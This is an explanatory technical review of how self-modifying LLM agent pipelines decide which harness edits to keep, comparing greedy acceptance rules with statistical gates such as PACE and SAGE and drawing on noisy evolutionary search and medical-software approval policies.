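# Quality gates for self-modifying AI pipelines: catching drift without blocking improvement

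## How a self-modifying pipeline decides which changes to keep

A self-modifying AI pipeline is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that changes parts of itself, tests the changed version, and keeps the change if the test goes well. The quality gate is the rule for deciding whether to keep a change. The proposer, often the same model that does the system's ordinary work, suggests changes. The validator, which may be a set of software tests, an answer key, or another model acting as judge, scores each version. The current version is the incumbent, and the changed version that might replace it is the candidate. Committing a candidate makes it the new incumbent.

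Most self-modifying pipelines from 2025 and 2026 change the language model's harness, not the model. The harness is the instructions, tools, memory and control code through which the model reads a task and acts on it.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it finds a formal proof that the rewrite is useful. It searches for proofs using axioms that describe its hardware, its code and the utility function it serves. Schmidhuber argued that the machine could not get stuck at a local optimum, a version that no small change improves although a better one exists further away, because before each rewrite it must also prove that continuing to search for an alternative would not be more useful. This gate is so strict that it also blocks helpful rewrites when the machine cannot prove that they help.

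That covers nearly everything of practical interest. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the proof requirement in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, arguing that without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove that a change to an AI system will be beneficial. Their example is a testing tool, which may help a coding agent in one setup and confuse it in another. So they run the changed agent on benchmark tasks and look at the results. Every other system described below does something similar. But test results are finite and noisy, so a gate that relies on them can be wrong.

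### One round of the loop

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the loop. At step k, the agent A_k consists of a fixed model M and an editable harness C_k. A proposed modification c produces the candidate A_k ⊕ c. If the gate accepts the candidate, A_{k+1} = A_k ⊕ c. Otherwise, the agent stays the same and A_{k+1} = A_k.

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to improve a skill document, a written guide that an agent reads before it starts work.

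1. **Propose.** The working model attempts a batch of training tasks with the current guide. A second model reads the transcripts in small groups, failures apart from successes, so that it picks up recurring mistakes and not one-off accidents. It drafts additions, deletions and replacements, ranks them, and applies only as many as a fixed edit budget allows.
2. **Score.** The working model attempts a separate set of selection tasks with the edited guide.
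3. **Decide.** The gate compares the resulting score with the incumbent's.
4. **Install.** If the score is higher, the edited guide becomes the current one. If it is not, the old guide stays, and the failed edit goes into a buffer together with the drop in score it caused.
5. **Propose again.** The next batch of tasks runs under whichever guide is now in force, and the proposer sees the buffer of failures.

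The last step separates this process from ordinary software testing, because every later proposal starts from the changes the gate has already accepted. In SkillOpt, the proposer is a separate model that the edits do not change. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) instead runs the proposer on the harness it is modifying, so each edit also affects how the next one is produced. A bad commit in such a system can damage both the pipeline's work and its ability to find a fix.

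Pipelines differ in what they let the proposer change. The simplest target is the prompt. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model MiniMax M2.5 often finished without producing the file that a task required. The gate accepted a rewritten opening instruction that told the agent to create a first version of the file as early as possible and then improve it. Skill documents are longer but still small. SkillOpt's are roughly 300 to 2,000 tokens long after one to four accepted edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits tools and code. Its base agent could only view or overwrite whole files. During a run in which its score on a set of real software bugs rose from 20% to 50%, it gave itself a tool for viewing selected lines and replacing selected strings.

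Weights are the least common target of self-modification. *HarnessX* (The Darwin Agent Team, 2026) alternated harness edits with reinforcement learning on the small model Qwen3.5-9B, using the same recorded attempts for both. Harness edits had to pass an accept-or-reject gate, but weight updates were applied after each round without one. A clipping rule in the training objective was the main limit on the size of those updates.

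### Two errors, one testing budget

A gate can accept a candidate that brings no true improvement, which is a false commit, or reject one that does, which is a missed improvement. A false commit is harmful if the candidate is worse than the current version. For a fixed amount of testing, moving the threshold makes one error less likely and the other more likely.

A small invented case shows the size of the exchange. Suppose incumbent and candidate attempt the same test items and disagree on 20 of them, meaning that exactly one of the two gets each of those items right. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, point out that only such discordant pairs carry any information about which version is better. Let a worthless edit win each of the 20 with probability 50%, like a coin, and let a truly better edit win each with probability 70%. The gate accepts a candidate that wins at least some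 required number. The binomial distribution gives the rest:

| Wins required out of 20 | Worthless edit gets in (false commit) | Better edit stays out (missed improvement) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 41% | 5% |
| 13 | 13% | 23% |
| 15 | 2% | 58% |
| 17 | 0.1% | 89% |

The top row is the greedy rule, which keeps any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. It rejects very few good edits but accepts two in five worthless ones. The rule in the bottom row almost never accepts a worthless edit, but it rejects nine in ten good ones. No row does well on both counts. More testing can reduce both errors together. With 40 discordant items and a bar of 26 wins, the false commit rate is 4% and the miss rate is 19%, both lower than in the second row. But each extra item requires another run of the agent, and long agent tasks are expensive.

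### Four acceptance rules in use

The published systems have settled on quite different rules. The table compares four of them.

| System | Condition for keeping a candidate | What the rule still lets through | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt, Yang and colleagues | Score on held-out selection tasks strictly above the incumbent's | Edits that break solved tasks, if gains elsewhere outweigh the losses | The proposer sees them as negative examples until the epoch ends |
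| Self-Harness, Zhang and colleagues | More passes on at least one of two task sets, and no fewer on the other | Broken tasks, if new passes in the same set make up for them | They stay in a log, and the incumbent stays as it was |
| HarnessX, Darwin Agent Team | No previously solved task fails, and the edit passes checks on its paperwork, configuration and build | Edits with no measured gain | The system archives them with the reason for rejection |
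| Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues | The new agent compiles and can still edit code | Agents that score worse than their parent | The system discards agents that no longer function |

SkillOpt's rule accepts a candidate that repairs eight tasks and breaks three, if all the tasks are in one selection set and each is worth one point, because the net gain is five. HarnessX rejects the same candidate because of the three broken tasks. In Self-Harness, the decision depends on how the repairs and breakages are split between the held-in set, whose failures the proposer has seen, and the held-out set. If the held-in set gains seven tasks while the held-out set gains one and loses three, the gate rejects the candidate even though the total has gone up. The Darwin Gödel Machine stores the candidate regardless. It has no single incumbent, and any agent in its archive can become the parent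 of the next one. An agent's probability of being chosen rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has.

SkillOpt and Self-Harness reject a candidate that changes no results. The gate in HarnessX would let it through, because none of its listed checks requires a higher score. A critic model reviews candidates before they reach the gate and can choose to send none forward, so whether a change must improve results depends on that model's judgement rather than on the fixed rule.

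A procedure can also be weaker than its stated rule. Self-Harness tests each edit separately against the current version, then merges all compatible edits that passed in the same round. Its published pseudocode doesn't test the merged version before adopting it, so two edits that each help alone could interfere when combined. HarnessX counts a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. If an edit cuts the agent's chance of solving a task from 95% to 70% per attempt, the task will still count as solved 91% of the time, so the drop usually won't trigger the ban on broken tasks.

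### Three things that go by the name of drift

The last weakness is that the system itself can drift, getting worse even though every change passed the gate. In *HarnessX*, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled simulated telecom customers, and the proposer added one "reminder" rule to its instructions in each of five consecutive rounds. Success rose from 89.5% to 100% by the fourth round, then slipped to 94.7% by the sixth. A sixth reminder in round 7 brought it down to 80.7%, because the rules had begun to contradict each other. The pipeline recovered by round 9, after the proposer replaced all the reminders. *HarnessX* also reports a longer run that did not recover, on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step research questions. A single harness for GPT-5.4 fell from 73.8% in round 4 to 49.5% by the end of 15 rounds. That is one run on 103 tasks, but the paper estimates the sampling error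 at about 8.5 points either way, and the fall is nearly three times that.

Inputs can drift even when the system doesn't change. Users start to ask for different things, or an outside service that the agent depends on becomes slower. The guarantees of Cai and colleagues hold for a fixed distribution of user tasks. When the distribution shifts, Cai and colleagues subtract the accumulated shift from the improvement they can guarantee, so enough small shifts can reduce the guaranteed improvement to zero even if no commit is faulty.

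The validator can drift too, so a score of 80 in round 10 may not mean what it meant in round 2. Some designs change the validator on purpose. *TransHarness* (2026) lists one such system, VERSE, which evolves its verification together with the agent. A vendor's update to a judge model would have a similar effect by accident. Self-Harness and HarnessX both keep the validator fixed. Self-Harness does so to make changes in results attributable to the harness, and HarnessX does so to keep scores comparable between versions.

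A gate that runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same items, at the same time and under the same validator compares them fairly, even if the inputs or validator have changed since the last round. But because it only tests whether the candidate is better than the incumbent, it cannot show that an incumbent approved months ago no longer suits the work. That requires measuring the incumbent separately against current tasks.

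### Two reasons for a standstill

If a pipeline goes many rounds without a commit, an outside observer can't tell whether the proposer has stopped producing good candidates or the gate is rejecting good ones.

Cai and colleagues define reachability, P, as the probability that one run of the proposer yields a modification that meets the stated standard of improvement. With N independent proposals, the chance of adopting such a modification is at most 1 − (1 − P)^N, whatever the gate does. If P is 2%, twenty proposals give at best a 33% chance. To account for the gate, they use a second, smaller probability, P⁺, which counts only modifications that exceed the standard by enough to allow for measurement error. The chance of adopting a qualified modification is at least (1 − β)(1 − (1 − P⁺)^N), where β is an upper bound on the probability that the measurements are misleading. If P is low, the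 proposer is the bottleneck. If P is reasonably high but P⁺ is close to zero, the proposer produces good candidates, but the tests are too coarse to show that they are good.

The *HarnessX* runs contain an example of each. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, the proposer spent rounds 4 to 7 mostly rewording prompts, which gained less than one point per round. The proposer predicts which tasks each edit will fix, and the share of those predictions that came true fell from 80% to zero, so there was little left for any gate to accept. The GAIA run with GPT-5.4 ended with no gain over its starting score because edits that fixed some questions broke others, and a single harness could not accommodate both. When the system could split into several variants and send each question to the variant with the best record on similar ones, the score reached 87.4%. Useful edits had therefore been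 available, at least for the questions on which the system was evolving, since the team did not test on unseen ones.

A pipeline can stop improving because its proposer no longer produces useful changes or because its gate rejects them, and the fix for one problem doesn't solve the other. Loosening the gate when the proposer has no useful changes left mostly makes the pipeline keep changes that don't help. If the gate can't detect improvements, a better proposer mostly leads to more rejections.

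### Four views on how to build the gate

Researchers who accept this description of the loop still disagree about the gate, and their positions fall into four broad groups.

- Wang and colleagues hold that a candidate should replace the incumbent only when a statistical test on paired results shows that its wins are unlikely to be luck.
- On the view that Cai and colleagues develop, what needs a limit is the total probability of a bad commit over the whole run, because many individually reasonable decisions can add up to a likely mistake.
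- For Zhang and colleagues, the builders of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system should also store versions that score worse, since some of them lead to better ones later.
- A fourth group would keep the gate before release fairly light and rely on trial release to a small share of traffic and on rollback, two safeguards that *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) also asks for, though in addition to held-out regression tests and safety checks and not in place of them.

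## The case for statistical evidence before each change

Self-modifying pipelines apply the greedy rule repeatedly, usually on the same tasks. Using it once risks little, since a higher score that was luck leads to only one small mistake, but every further round is another test, and nobody corrects for the number of tests. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) likens such a system to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps whatever reaches significance.

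Suppose each candidate disagrees with the incumbent on 8 tasks, so the greedy rule accepts it if it wins 5 or more. For a worthless change, all 256 sequences of wins and losses are equally likely, and 93 of them contain at least five wins, so the rule accepts the change about 36% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, twenty such proposals yield about 7 false commits, and the chance of none is roughly one in 8,000. Even a harmful change that wins only 40% of its disagreements is accepted 17% of the time.

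The value of statistical evidence before each change depends on how many proposed changes are worthless. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for question sorting, bank enquiries and school maths, and scored every candidate on 600 tasks not used for selection. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the setting, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. A gate in such a loop should therefore reject most of the changes it tests.

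A larger test set has limited benefit because the noise in a score shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Halving the noise takes four times as many tasks, and meanwhile the number of comparisons keeps growing. Fresh tasks every round would solve the problem, but ZayxShawn points out that few pipelines have a steady supply of new tasks with known answers. The proposal is therefore to require stronger evidence from the existing tasks before accepting a change.

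### The optimizer's curse

Many pipelines draft several candidates per round and pick the one with the highest score. That score is too high on average, even if each individual measurement is unbiased, because a candidate is more likely to come first when luck has helped it. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to* "The Optimizer's Curse", a note on their own article of the year before, give its size for a choice among three options. If all three are equally good, the winner's score overstates its value by 0.85 standard errors on average. If the true values lie one standard error apart, the overstatement is 0.54, and at three standard errors it falls to 0.07. (The original article had put the middle figure at 0.22, because of a fault in the simulation.)

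The curse is thus worst when candidates are nearly equal, as rewrites of the same prompt tend to be. Hu and Tang give a formula for this. Let s be the standard deviation of the true effects among a round's candidates, and e the standard deviation of the measurement error specific to each candidate. The measured effects then have a standard deviation σ = √(s² + e²). On average, the highest-scoring of K candidates leads the round's mean by σκ, where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. Only a share s²/σ² of that lead is real.

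Suppose the true quality of four candidates has a standard deviation (s) of 3 points and measurement noise has a standard deviation (e) of 6 points. These numbers are invented but plausible. The measured scores then have a standard deviation (σ) of 6.7 points. On average, the winner leads the candidates' mean score by 6.9 points, of which 1.4 reflect a real difference in quality. In the recorded runs, the real share of the lead ranged from 1% to 51% when scores were based on 16 tasks.

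A gate produces the same effect with only one candidate per round. A candidate that is one standard error worse than the incumbent passes the greedy rule 16% of the time, and the log then records an improvement even though the system has become worse. When such a candidate passes, its measured gain overstates its true effect by 1.5 standard errors on average.

### Incumbents with lucky scores

When a change is committed because of a lucky score, the next candidate has to beat that inflated score. Suppose the incumbent has a true success rate of 70% but scored 78% when it was accepted. A candidate with a true rate of 74% is a real improvement, but if scores have a standard error of 5 points, it beats 78% only about one time in five. It would beat an accurate score of 70% about four times in five.

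Researchers in evolutionary computation studied this problem long before it arose for language models. *Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment* (Arnold and Beyer, 2001) analysed an algorithm that keeps a single parent solution and produces one randomly altered offspring per generation. The offspring replaces the parent if its noisy score is better. Until it is replaced, the parent keeps the score it received on entry. Arnold and Beyer called the gap between recorded and true quality overvaluation. Unless the random changes were very large, a considerable part of this gap built up within the first few generations. Offspring then replaced parents less often, and for some sizes of random change the search stalled for long periods.

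Re-scoring the parent in every generation to correct its overvaluation can make performance worse. Arnold and Beyer found this on a test function where quality depends only on the distance to a single optimum. Under strong noise, the version that re-scored its parent lost ground on average over a wide range of settings, while the version that never re-scored did not. Without re-scoring, the parent's inflated score kept out offspring whose small lead was mostly noise. But the score was more inflated than it should have been, and they concluded that re-scoring the parent occasionally might work better than doing so always or never.

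Antipov and Doerr (2024) went further in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, proving that a similar algorithm without re-scoring can solve a standard benchmark on bit strings even if noise corrupts a constant share of all evaluations. With re-scoring, the tolerable share shrinks rapidly as the strings get longer. In their experiments with 512-bit strings and an average of one corrupted bit per evaluation, the version with re-scoring got less than a tenth of the way to the solution in the time allowed, while the version without it reached the solution in every run. Re-scoring can cause a different mistake, because the parent occasionally gets an unlucky score and a worse offspring replaces it.

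Both results concern random changes to simple mathematical objects, and each comparison uses a single noisy measurement per solution. But the same mechanism applies to self-modifying pipelines. If the incumbent's recorded score was lucky, it acts as an unintended threshold for new changes. Re-scoring the incumbent while keeping the greedy rule removes that threshold without replacing it.

In language-model loops the inflation is large when the test set is small. After 11 to 20 rounds under the greedy rule, Hu and Tang found that it had grown by 13.6 points with 16 tasks, 7.2 points with 64 and 1.7 points with 256. They are less sure that the inflation blocked anything valuable. Of the late candidates, 14% were better than the incumbent by up to 1.8 points, which is within measurement error, and almost none beat it by more. Re-scoring on the same tasks would not have removed the inflation,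 because it averages out the randomness in the agent's behaviour but leaves the advantage of an incumbent whose behaviour happens to suit those 16 tasks. In one setting Hu and Tang removed that advantage by drawing new tasks every round, and the final gain was no higher, though they had only three runs.

### Comparing two versions task by task

A statistical gate runs both versions on the same tasks at each decision and uses a deliberately chosen threshold. This removes a large source of noise, because a candidate can't score higher just by drawing easier tasks. If two versions each solve half of all tasks and each attempts a separate sample of 40, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 11 points. The standard error falls to 5 points if both attempt the same 40 tasks and their results differ on a tenth of them.

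A greedy gate that scores both versions on one test set already gets this benefit, because the difference between the totals equals wins minus losses. But it discards the separate counts. A net gain of two tasks may consist of two wins and no losses, or of twelve wins and ten losses. We would expect the second record from a change that shuffles results at random. McNemar's test, in use since 1947, takes the wins and losses separately and computes how often the result would be at least as good if a fair coin decided each one.

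### PACE: a bet on each disagreement

PACE, short for Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation, turns the same comparison into a betting game.

1. The gate starts with a wealth of 1 for each new candidate.
2. It runs incumbent and candidate on the next test task. If both succeed or both fail, it moves on.
3. If only the candidate succeeds, the gate multiplies the wealth by 1.5. If only the incumbent succeeds, it multiplies the wealth by 0.5.
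4. As soon as the wealth reaches 20, the gate commits the candidate. If the tasks run out first, it keeps the incumbent.

Eight straight wins are enough, since 1.5 to the eighth power is 25.6, while seven wins reach only 17.1. A single early loss halves the wealth, so the candidate then needs ten wins, which bring it to 28.8; nine would leave it at 19.2. Each loss cancels about 1.7 wins, so over the long run wealth tends to grow only for candidates that win more than about 63% of their disagreements.

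The threshold of 20 comes from Ville's inequality. If a player starts with 1, can't go into debt, and plays a game that is fair or tilted against her, the probability that her wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long she plays and whenever she stops. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent wins at most half of the disagreements, so betting on it is such a game, and the chance that PACE ever commits it is at most 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% means raising the threshold to 100, which takes twelve straight wins to reach.

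Unlike an ordinary significance test, PACE limits false acceptances no matter when the tester decides to stop. A gate that recomputed a McNemar test after every task and stopped at the first result below 5% would accept worthless candidates far more often than 5% of the time, because every check is another chance for a lucky result. An ordinary test requires the number of tasks to be fixed in advance, whereas PACE can stop as soon as the evidence suffices and save the remaining runs.

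In the example of twenty worthless proposals with eight disagreements each, PACE would commit only a candidate that won all eight. A worthless candidate does that by chance once in 256 tries, so the expected number of false commits falls from about 7 to 0.08.

### How PACE did against the greedy rule

ZayxShawn tested the gate on small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, using GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A separate model proposed one edit to the system prompt per round. Both gates used the same 40 test tasks for every decision, and an audit on 120 further tasks measured each commit's actual effect. A commit counted as false if audited accuracy did not rise.

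In the first series of runs, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it would bring a large gain while the other edits were mostly noise. The second series had no large gain to find, and the agent sampled its answers at random (temperature 0.7), as agents in real use often do.

| Series and model | Runs | Greedy: commits per run | Greedy: share false | Greedy: accuracy change | PACE: commits per run | PACE: accuracy change |
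|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw, 1.5B | 5 | 3.4 | 42% | +57 points | 1.0 | +57 points |
| Planted flaw, 3B | 5 | 3.0 | 30% | +54 points | 1.0 | +74 points |
| Random sampling, 0.5B | 3 | 20.7 | 82% | −5 points | 0.3 | 0 |
| Random sampling, 1.5B | 3 | 15.3 | 72% | −3 points | 0.3 | −1 point |
| Random sampling, 3B | 3 | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

PACE made one commit in each planted-flaw run, and it was always correct. With the 1.5B model, it used 1,712 test evaluations, compared with 2,080 for the greedy rule. Its 20-point lead with the 3B model is less certain because the greedy rule's results had a standard deviation of 30 points across runs, and ZayxShawn puts the gap within the noise of five runs. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks matched PACE's accuracy, so these runs favour statistical testing over the greedy rule, but not the betting version in particular.

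A planted flaw worth 57 points is easy to detect, so ZayxShawn repeated the 1.5B runs with a milder flaw, whose removal was worth 18 percentage points of accuracy. PACE gained 14 of those points, again without a false commit. The greedy rule gained all 18, but 17% of its commits were harmful.

In the random-sampling runs, the greedy rule rewrote the prompt 13 to 21 times per run, while PACE hardly ever did. A third of PACE's commits there counted as false, but it made too few for that share to mean much. It is less clear how much damage was done. The smallest model lost 4.9 ± 3.0 points, the middle one lost 3.1 ± 7.0, and the largest lost nothing, although all its commits counted as false. Most false commits in these runs probably made no difference. The audit is also imprecise. If two versions disagree on a tenth of the tasks, a comparison on 120 tasks has a standard error of nearly 3 points,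 so an edit that truly added one point would count as false more than a third of the time. The number of pointless rewrites is better established, and the pattern held on a second set of arithmetic problems and on multiple-choice science questions, where the greedy rule made 12 to 16 commits per run and PACE made none.

### SAGE: an exact test that penalises broken tasks

PACE treats a win and a loss as equal evidence in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues argue that losses should count for more, since a commit is hard to undo and breaking something that works is worse than leaving a fault unfixed. Their gate, SAGE, counts the wins w and losses l over a fixed set of tasks and gives each loss a weight λ of at least 1. It commits a candidate only if three conditions hold.

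First, w − λl must be positive, which means the candidate must win more than λ/(1 + λ) of the disagreements. This threshold is one half if λ = 1 and two thirds if λ = 2.

The record must also be unlikely to arise by luck. SAGE computes the probability that a candidate would win at least w of w + l disagreements if it won each one with exactly the break-even probability. This p-value must be below a chosen level α. With λ = 1, this is the exact McNemar test. The equation in *SAGE* has "more than w" instead of "at least w", apparently a misprint. The accompanying remark that p equals 1 when there are no disagreements is true only for "at least w".

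Finally, a candidate may break no more than a share τ of the tasks that the incumbent solves, however many new tasks it solves. If τ is 5% and the incumbent solves 50 tasks, a candidate that breaks three of them is rejected.

With λ = 1, a record of 5 wins to 3 losses has a p-value of 93/256, or 36%, as in the example above. A record of 8 wins to 0 losses has a p-value of 1/256, or 0.4%. The greedy rule accepts both. The table compares these records with two others at α = 5%, ignoring the cap.

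| Wins–losses | Greedy rule | SAGE, λ = 1 | SAGE, λ = 2 | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–3 | accepts | rejects (p = 36%) | rejects (p = 74%) | rejects (wealth 0.9) |
| 7–1 | accepts | accepts (p = 3.5%) | rejects (p = 20%) | rejects (wealth 8.5) |
| 8–0 | accepts | accepts (p = 0.4%) | accepts (p = 3.9%) | accepts (wealth 25.6) |
| 10–1 | accepts | accepts (p = 0.6%) | rejects (p = 7.5%) | accepts (wealth 28.8) |

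PACE rejects a record of seven wins to one loss, which the exact test with equal weights accepts. This strictness is one tradeoff of being able to stop at any moment. Doubling the weight on losses has a larger effect, making SAGE reject even ten wins to one loss, which both other tests accept.

Another way to counter the optimizer's curse is to shrink every score towards the average before comparing candidates. Wang and colleagues decided against this because candidates that attempt the same tasks share part of their errors, which distorts the usual estimate of how much to shrink, and because more accurate individual scores may not produce a better ranking. Hu and Tang avoided the first problem by estimating the shrinkage from task-by-task differences between candidates. With 16 tasks, this brought the winners' average measured lead to within 0.6 points of the true one, compared with a gap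 of 5 points without it. The method was less successful for deciding what to keep. A gate that combined this kind of shrinkage with results from a pilot run ended an average of 2.1 points (± 1.1) below the greedy rule.

### SAGE on twenty combinations of model and benchmark

Wang and colleagues attached their gate to SkillOpt, whose own rule is greedy, without changing the proposer or the budget. They ran four open models (DeepSeek-V4-flash, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.6) on five benchmarks. The table gives averages over the four models. The broken-task rate is the share of the incumbent's solved tasks that an accepted edit breaks. The middle score column gives results for a reduced version of SAGE that compares task by task but omits the significance test.

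| Benchmark | Broken tasks, greedy | Broken tasks, SAGE | Final score, greedy | Final score, no significance test | Final score, full SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath (advanced maths) | 34.8% | 0% | 36.9 | 49.2 | 52.3 |
| OfficeQA (questions on business documents) | 41.5% | 0% | 39.4 | 48.3 | 52.2 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 17.4% | 0% | 51.7 | 53.1 | 54.3 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 5.9% | 2.9% | 67.7 | 72.1 | 74.5 |
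| SearchQA (trivia with search results) | 4.0% | 2.5% | 77.2 | 81.0 | 83.2 |

SAGE broke fewer tasks than the greedy rule in 19 of the 20 combinations and the same number in the other, GLM-5.2 on SearchQA. It had the highest final score in all 20, beating plain SkillOpt by an average of 8.73 points. Task-by-task comparison accounts for 6.20 of those points and the significance test for the remaining 2.53.

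The larger contribution, 6.20 points, must come from the extra weight on losses or from the cap, both of which favor edits that break little. Without them, the task-by-task condition would only require more wins than losses, which is the greedy rule. The evidence for requiring statistical significance itself is the 2.53-point contribution. It is positive in every combination, which would rarely happen by chance alone, but *SAGE* doesn't report how many runs each score is based on or how many tasks the gate based its decisions on.

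Wang and colleagues attribute SAGE's gains to the damage it prevents, and say the gains grow with the risk of breaking tasks. That explanation fits LiveMath and OfficeQA but fits the other benchmarks poorly. On SpreadsheetBench, the greedy rule broke 17% of solved tasks, and SAGE prevented all of that damage but gained only 2.6 points. On ALFWorld, the greedy rule broke under 6%, yet SAGE gained 6.8 points, and 11.5 for MiniMax-M3 alone. Part of the improvement must come from something else, perhaps from how each rejected edit changes what the proposer tries next.

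### Objections to testing each change

Both papers acknowledge that the guarantees hold for only one decision at a time. If twenty worthless candidates each have a 5% chance of being accepted, the expected number of false commits is one, and the chance of at least one is 64% if the decisions are independent. Limiting the total error over a run requires an error budget, which neither gate has. The 5% figure also assumes that the pipeline chose the candidate before looking at its results. If the pipeline scores four worthless candidates with 8 disagreements each and then tests only the best, the chance of seven or more wins rises from 3.5% to about 13%. Reusing the same tasks in later rounds weakens the guarantee further. ZayxShawn treats the effect of reuse as a question for experiment that its theorem doesn't cover.

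PACE was tested only on prompt edits, with one proposer and models of at most 3 billion parameters from one family. The gate needs only a list of wins and losses, so ZayxShawn argues that it could also be used on skills or code, but reports no results for either.

SAGE covers more models and more realistic work, but it also has more settings to get wrong. Wang and colleagues tuned λ, α and τ on held-out data and do not report the values, so another team would have to tune them again. The gate also needs a validator that returns pass or fail, and a judge model that scores out of ten would require a different test. SAGE counts wins regardless of size, so it can miss a small but consistent improvement.

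Hu and Tang raise a more basic doubt about whether testing each change improves the final system. They wrote down their hypotheses in advance and ran each combination of gate, model and task eight times. On TREC, a question-sorting benchmark, a McNemar gate at the 5% level finished 7.4 points below the greedy rule with the 1.5B model and 12.3 points below with the 7B model. A two-stage gate, which chose a candidate on one half of the tasks and confirmed it on the other, did no better than the greedy rule overall. Hu and Tang also did not reproduce the decline that ZayxShawn had seen in small models. On a benchmark of bank customers' questions, greedy loops with 16 tasks finished 0.6 ± 0.7 points below their starting accuracy, while the loops' own recorded score rose by 12.5 points.

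The design of the loops explains part of this. They started from a one-sentence instruction, and on TREC between 75% and 100% of the first rewrites were real improvements, so accepting almost any change was correct for the most important decision. The test sets were also very small. With 16 tasks, the smallest size in the study, a McNemar gate at the 5% level requires at least five wins without a loss, a measured gain of 31 points. PACE would require eight wins without a loss, or ten with one.

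## The case for limiting errors over the whole run

PACE and SAGE limit the chance of a mistake at each decision, so false commits still accumulate over the hundreds of decisions that a self-modifying pipeline may make. A gate may also deliberately accept a candidate that is slightly worse on one measure because it is cheaper or better on another, and over many commits these small losses add up to a large one. On this view, the gate has to limit total errors and losses over the run as well as test each change.

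### Bio-creep in medical software

Permitted losses first caused concern in drug trials. A new drug with milder side effects can be acceptable even if it is slightly less effective than the old one. The trial therefore sets a noninferiority margin, the largest acceptable loss of effectiveness. If each new drug is compared only with the latest approved one, these losses can add up, a problem statisticians call bio-creep. With a margin of 1 percentage point, a treatment that works for 79% of patients can replace one that works for 80%, and one that works for 78% can then replace that. After ten approvals, the rate can fall to 70% even though every drug stayed within the margin.

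In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked whether the same could happen to diagnostic software. Until 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval. That year it proposed letting manufacturers set an update protocol in advance and then release any update that passes. Such a protocol is a quality gate, and Feng and colleagues assumed that the manufacturer may submit any update to it, including ones that make the software worse.

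In their simulations, the software has a sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and a specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update is acceptable if it improves one of the two and lowers the other by no more than 5 points. A series of acceptable updates can still make the software worse on both measures. Suppose one update loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 points of specificity, and the next does the reverse. Each is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points.

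Feng and colleagues compared several policies, including Reset, which tests each update against the current version at the 5% level, and Baseline, which tests it against the original version. Neither limits the total number of errors.

A third policy limits the bad approval count (BAC), the expected number of approvals within a window of 15 time steps that are unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. The limit in the simulations was 0.2. The policy assigns a share of this allowance to each new update's tests, and the share becomes available again when those tests leave the window. It compares the update with all earlier approved versions, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. A bad update is approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail, so each comparison can use the update's full share.

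The last policy, BABR (for bad approval and benchmark ratios), makes the same comparisons but divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of benchmarks. A benchmark is an approved version that has proved better than the previous benchmark on both measures, with no margin. Each new benchmark gives the manufacturer a larger allowance for further tests.

The table gives average sensitivity over 50 simulated runs. The results for specificity are nearly the same.

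| Policy | Proposals slowly get worse: at the end | Proposals improve and decline in turn: at the end | Every proposal is a large gain: average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | no better than chance | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

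When the proposals slowly got worse, Reset approved about nine of them and lost 7 points, while BAC and BABR approved about one and lost 1 point. Baseline also did well in that case, but it failed when the proposals alternately improved and declined. Once the software was far better than the original, it could lose most of that gain and still pass Baseline's comparison with the original.

The stricter policies were slower when every proposal was good, because a smaller allowance means waiting for more patient data. BAC averaged 75.3% over the run, against 77.1% for Reset. By the end, both had reached about 80%, so the price was delay and not a permanent loss. (The article's text mentions a final gap of 4% between BABR and Reset, which its own table does not show.)

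The 15-step window limits this drawback. With an unlimited window, the allowance used by earlier tests would never be restored, so later tests would get smaller and smaller shares until even good updates could hardly pass. Statisticians call this alpha-death, after α, the symbol for a test's error rate. But the window also weakens the guarantee. An expected 0.2 bad approvals in every 15 steps can add up to between two and three over 200 steps. Feng and colleagues conclude that no automatic policy of this kind can control errors indefinitely and still approve good updates quickly. They suggest that experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

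These results assume that the patient population stays the same. In a simulation where the ranking of versions kept changing over time, BAC ended at a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating.

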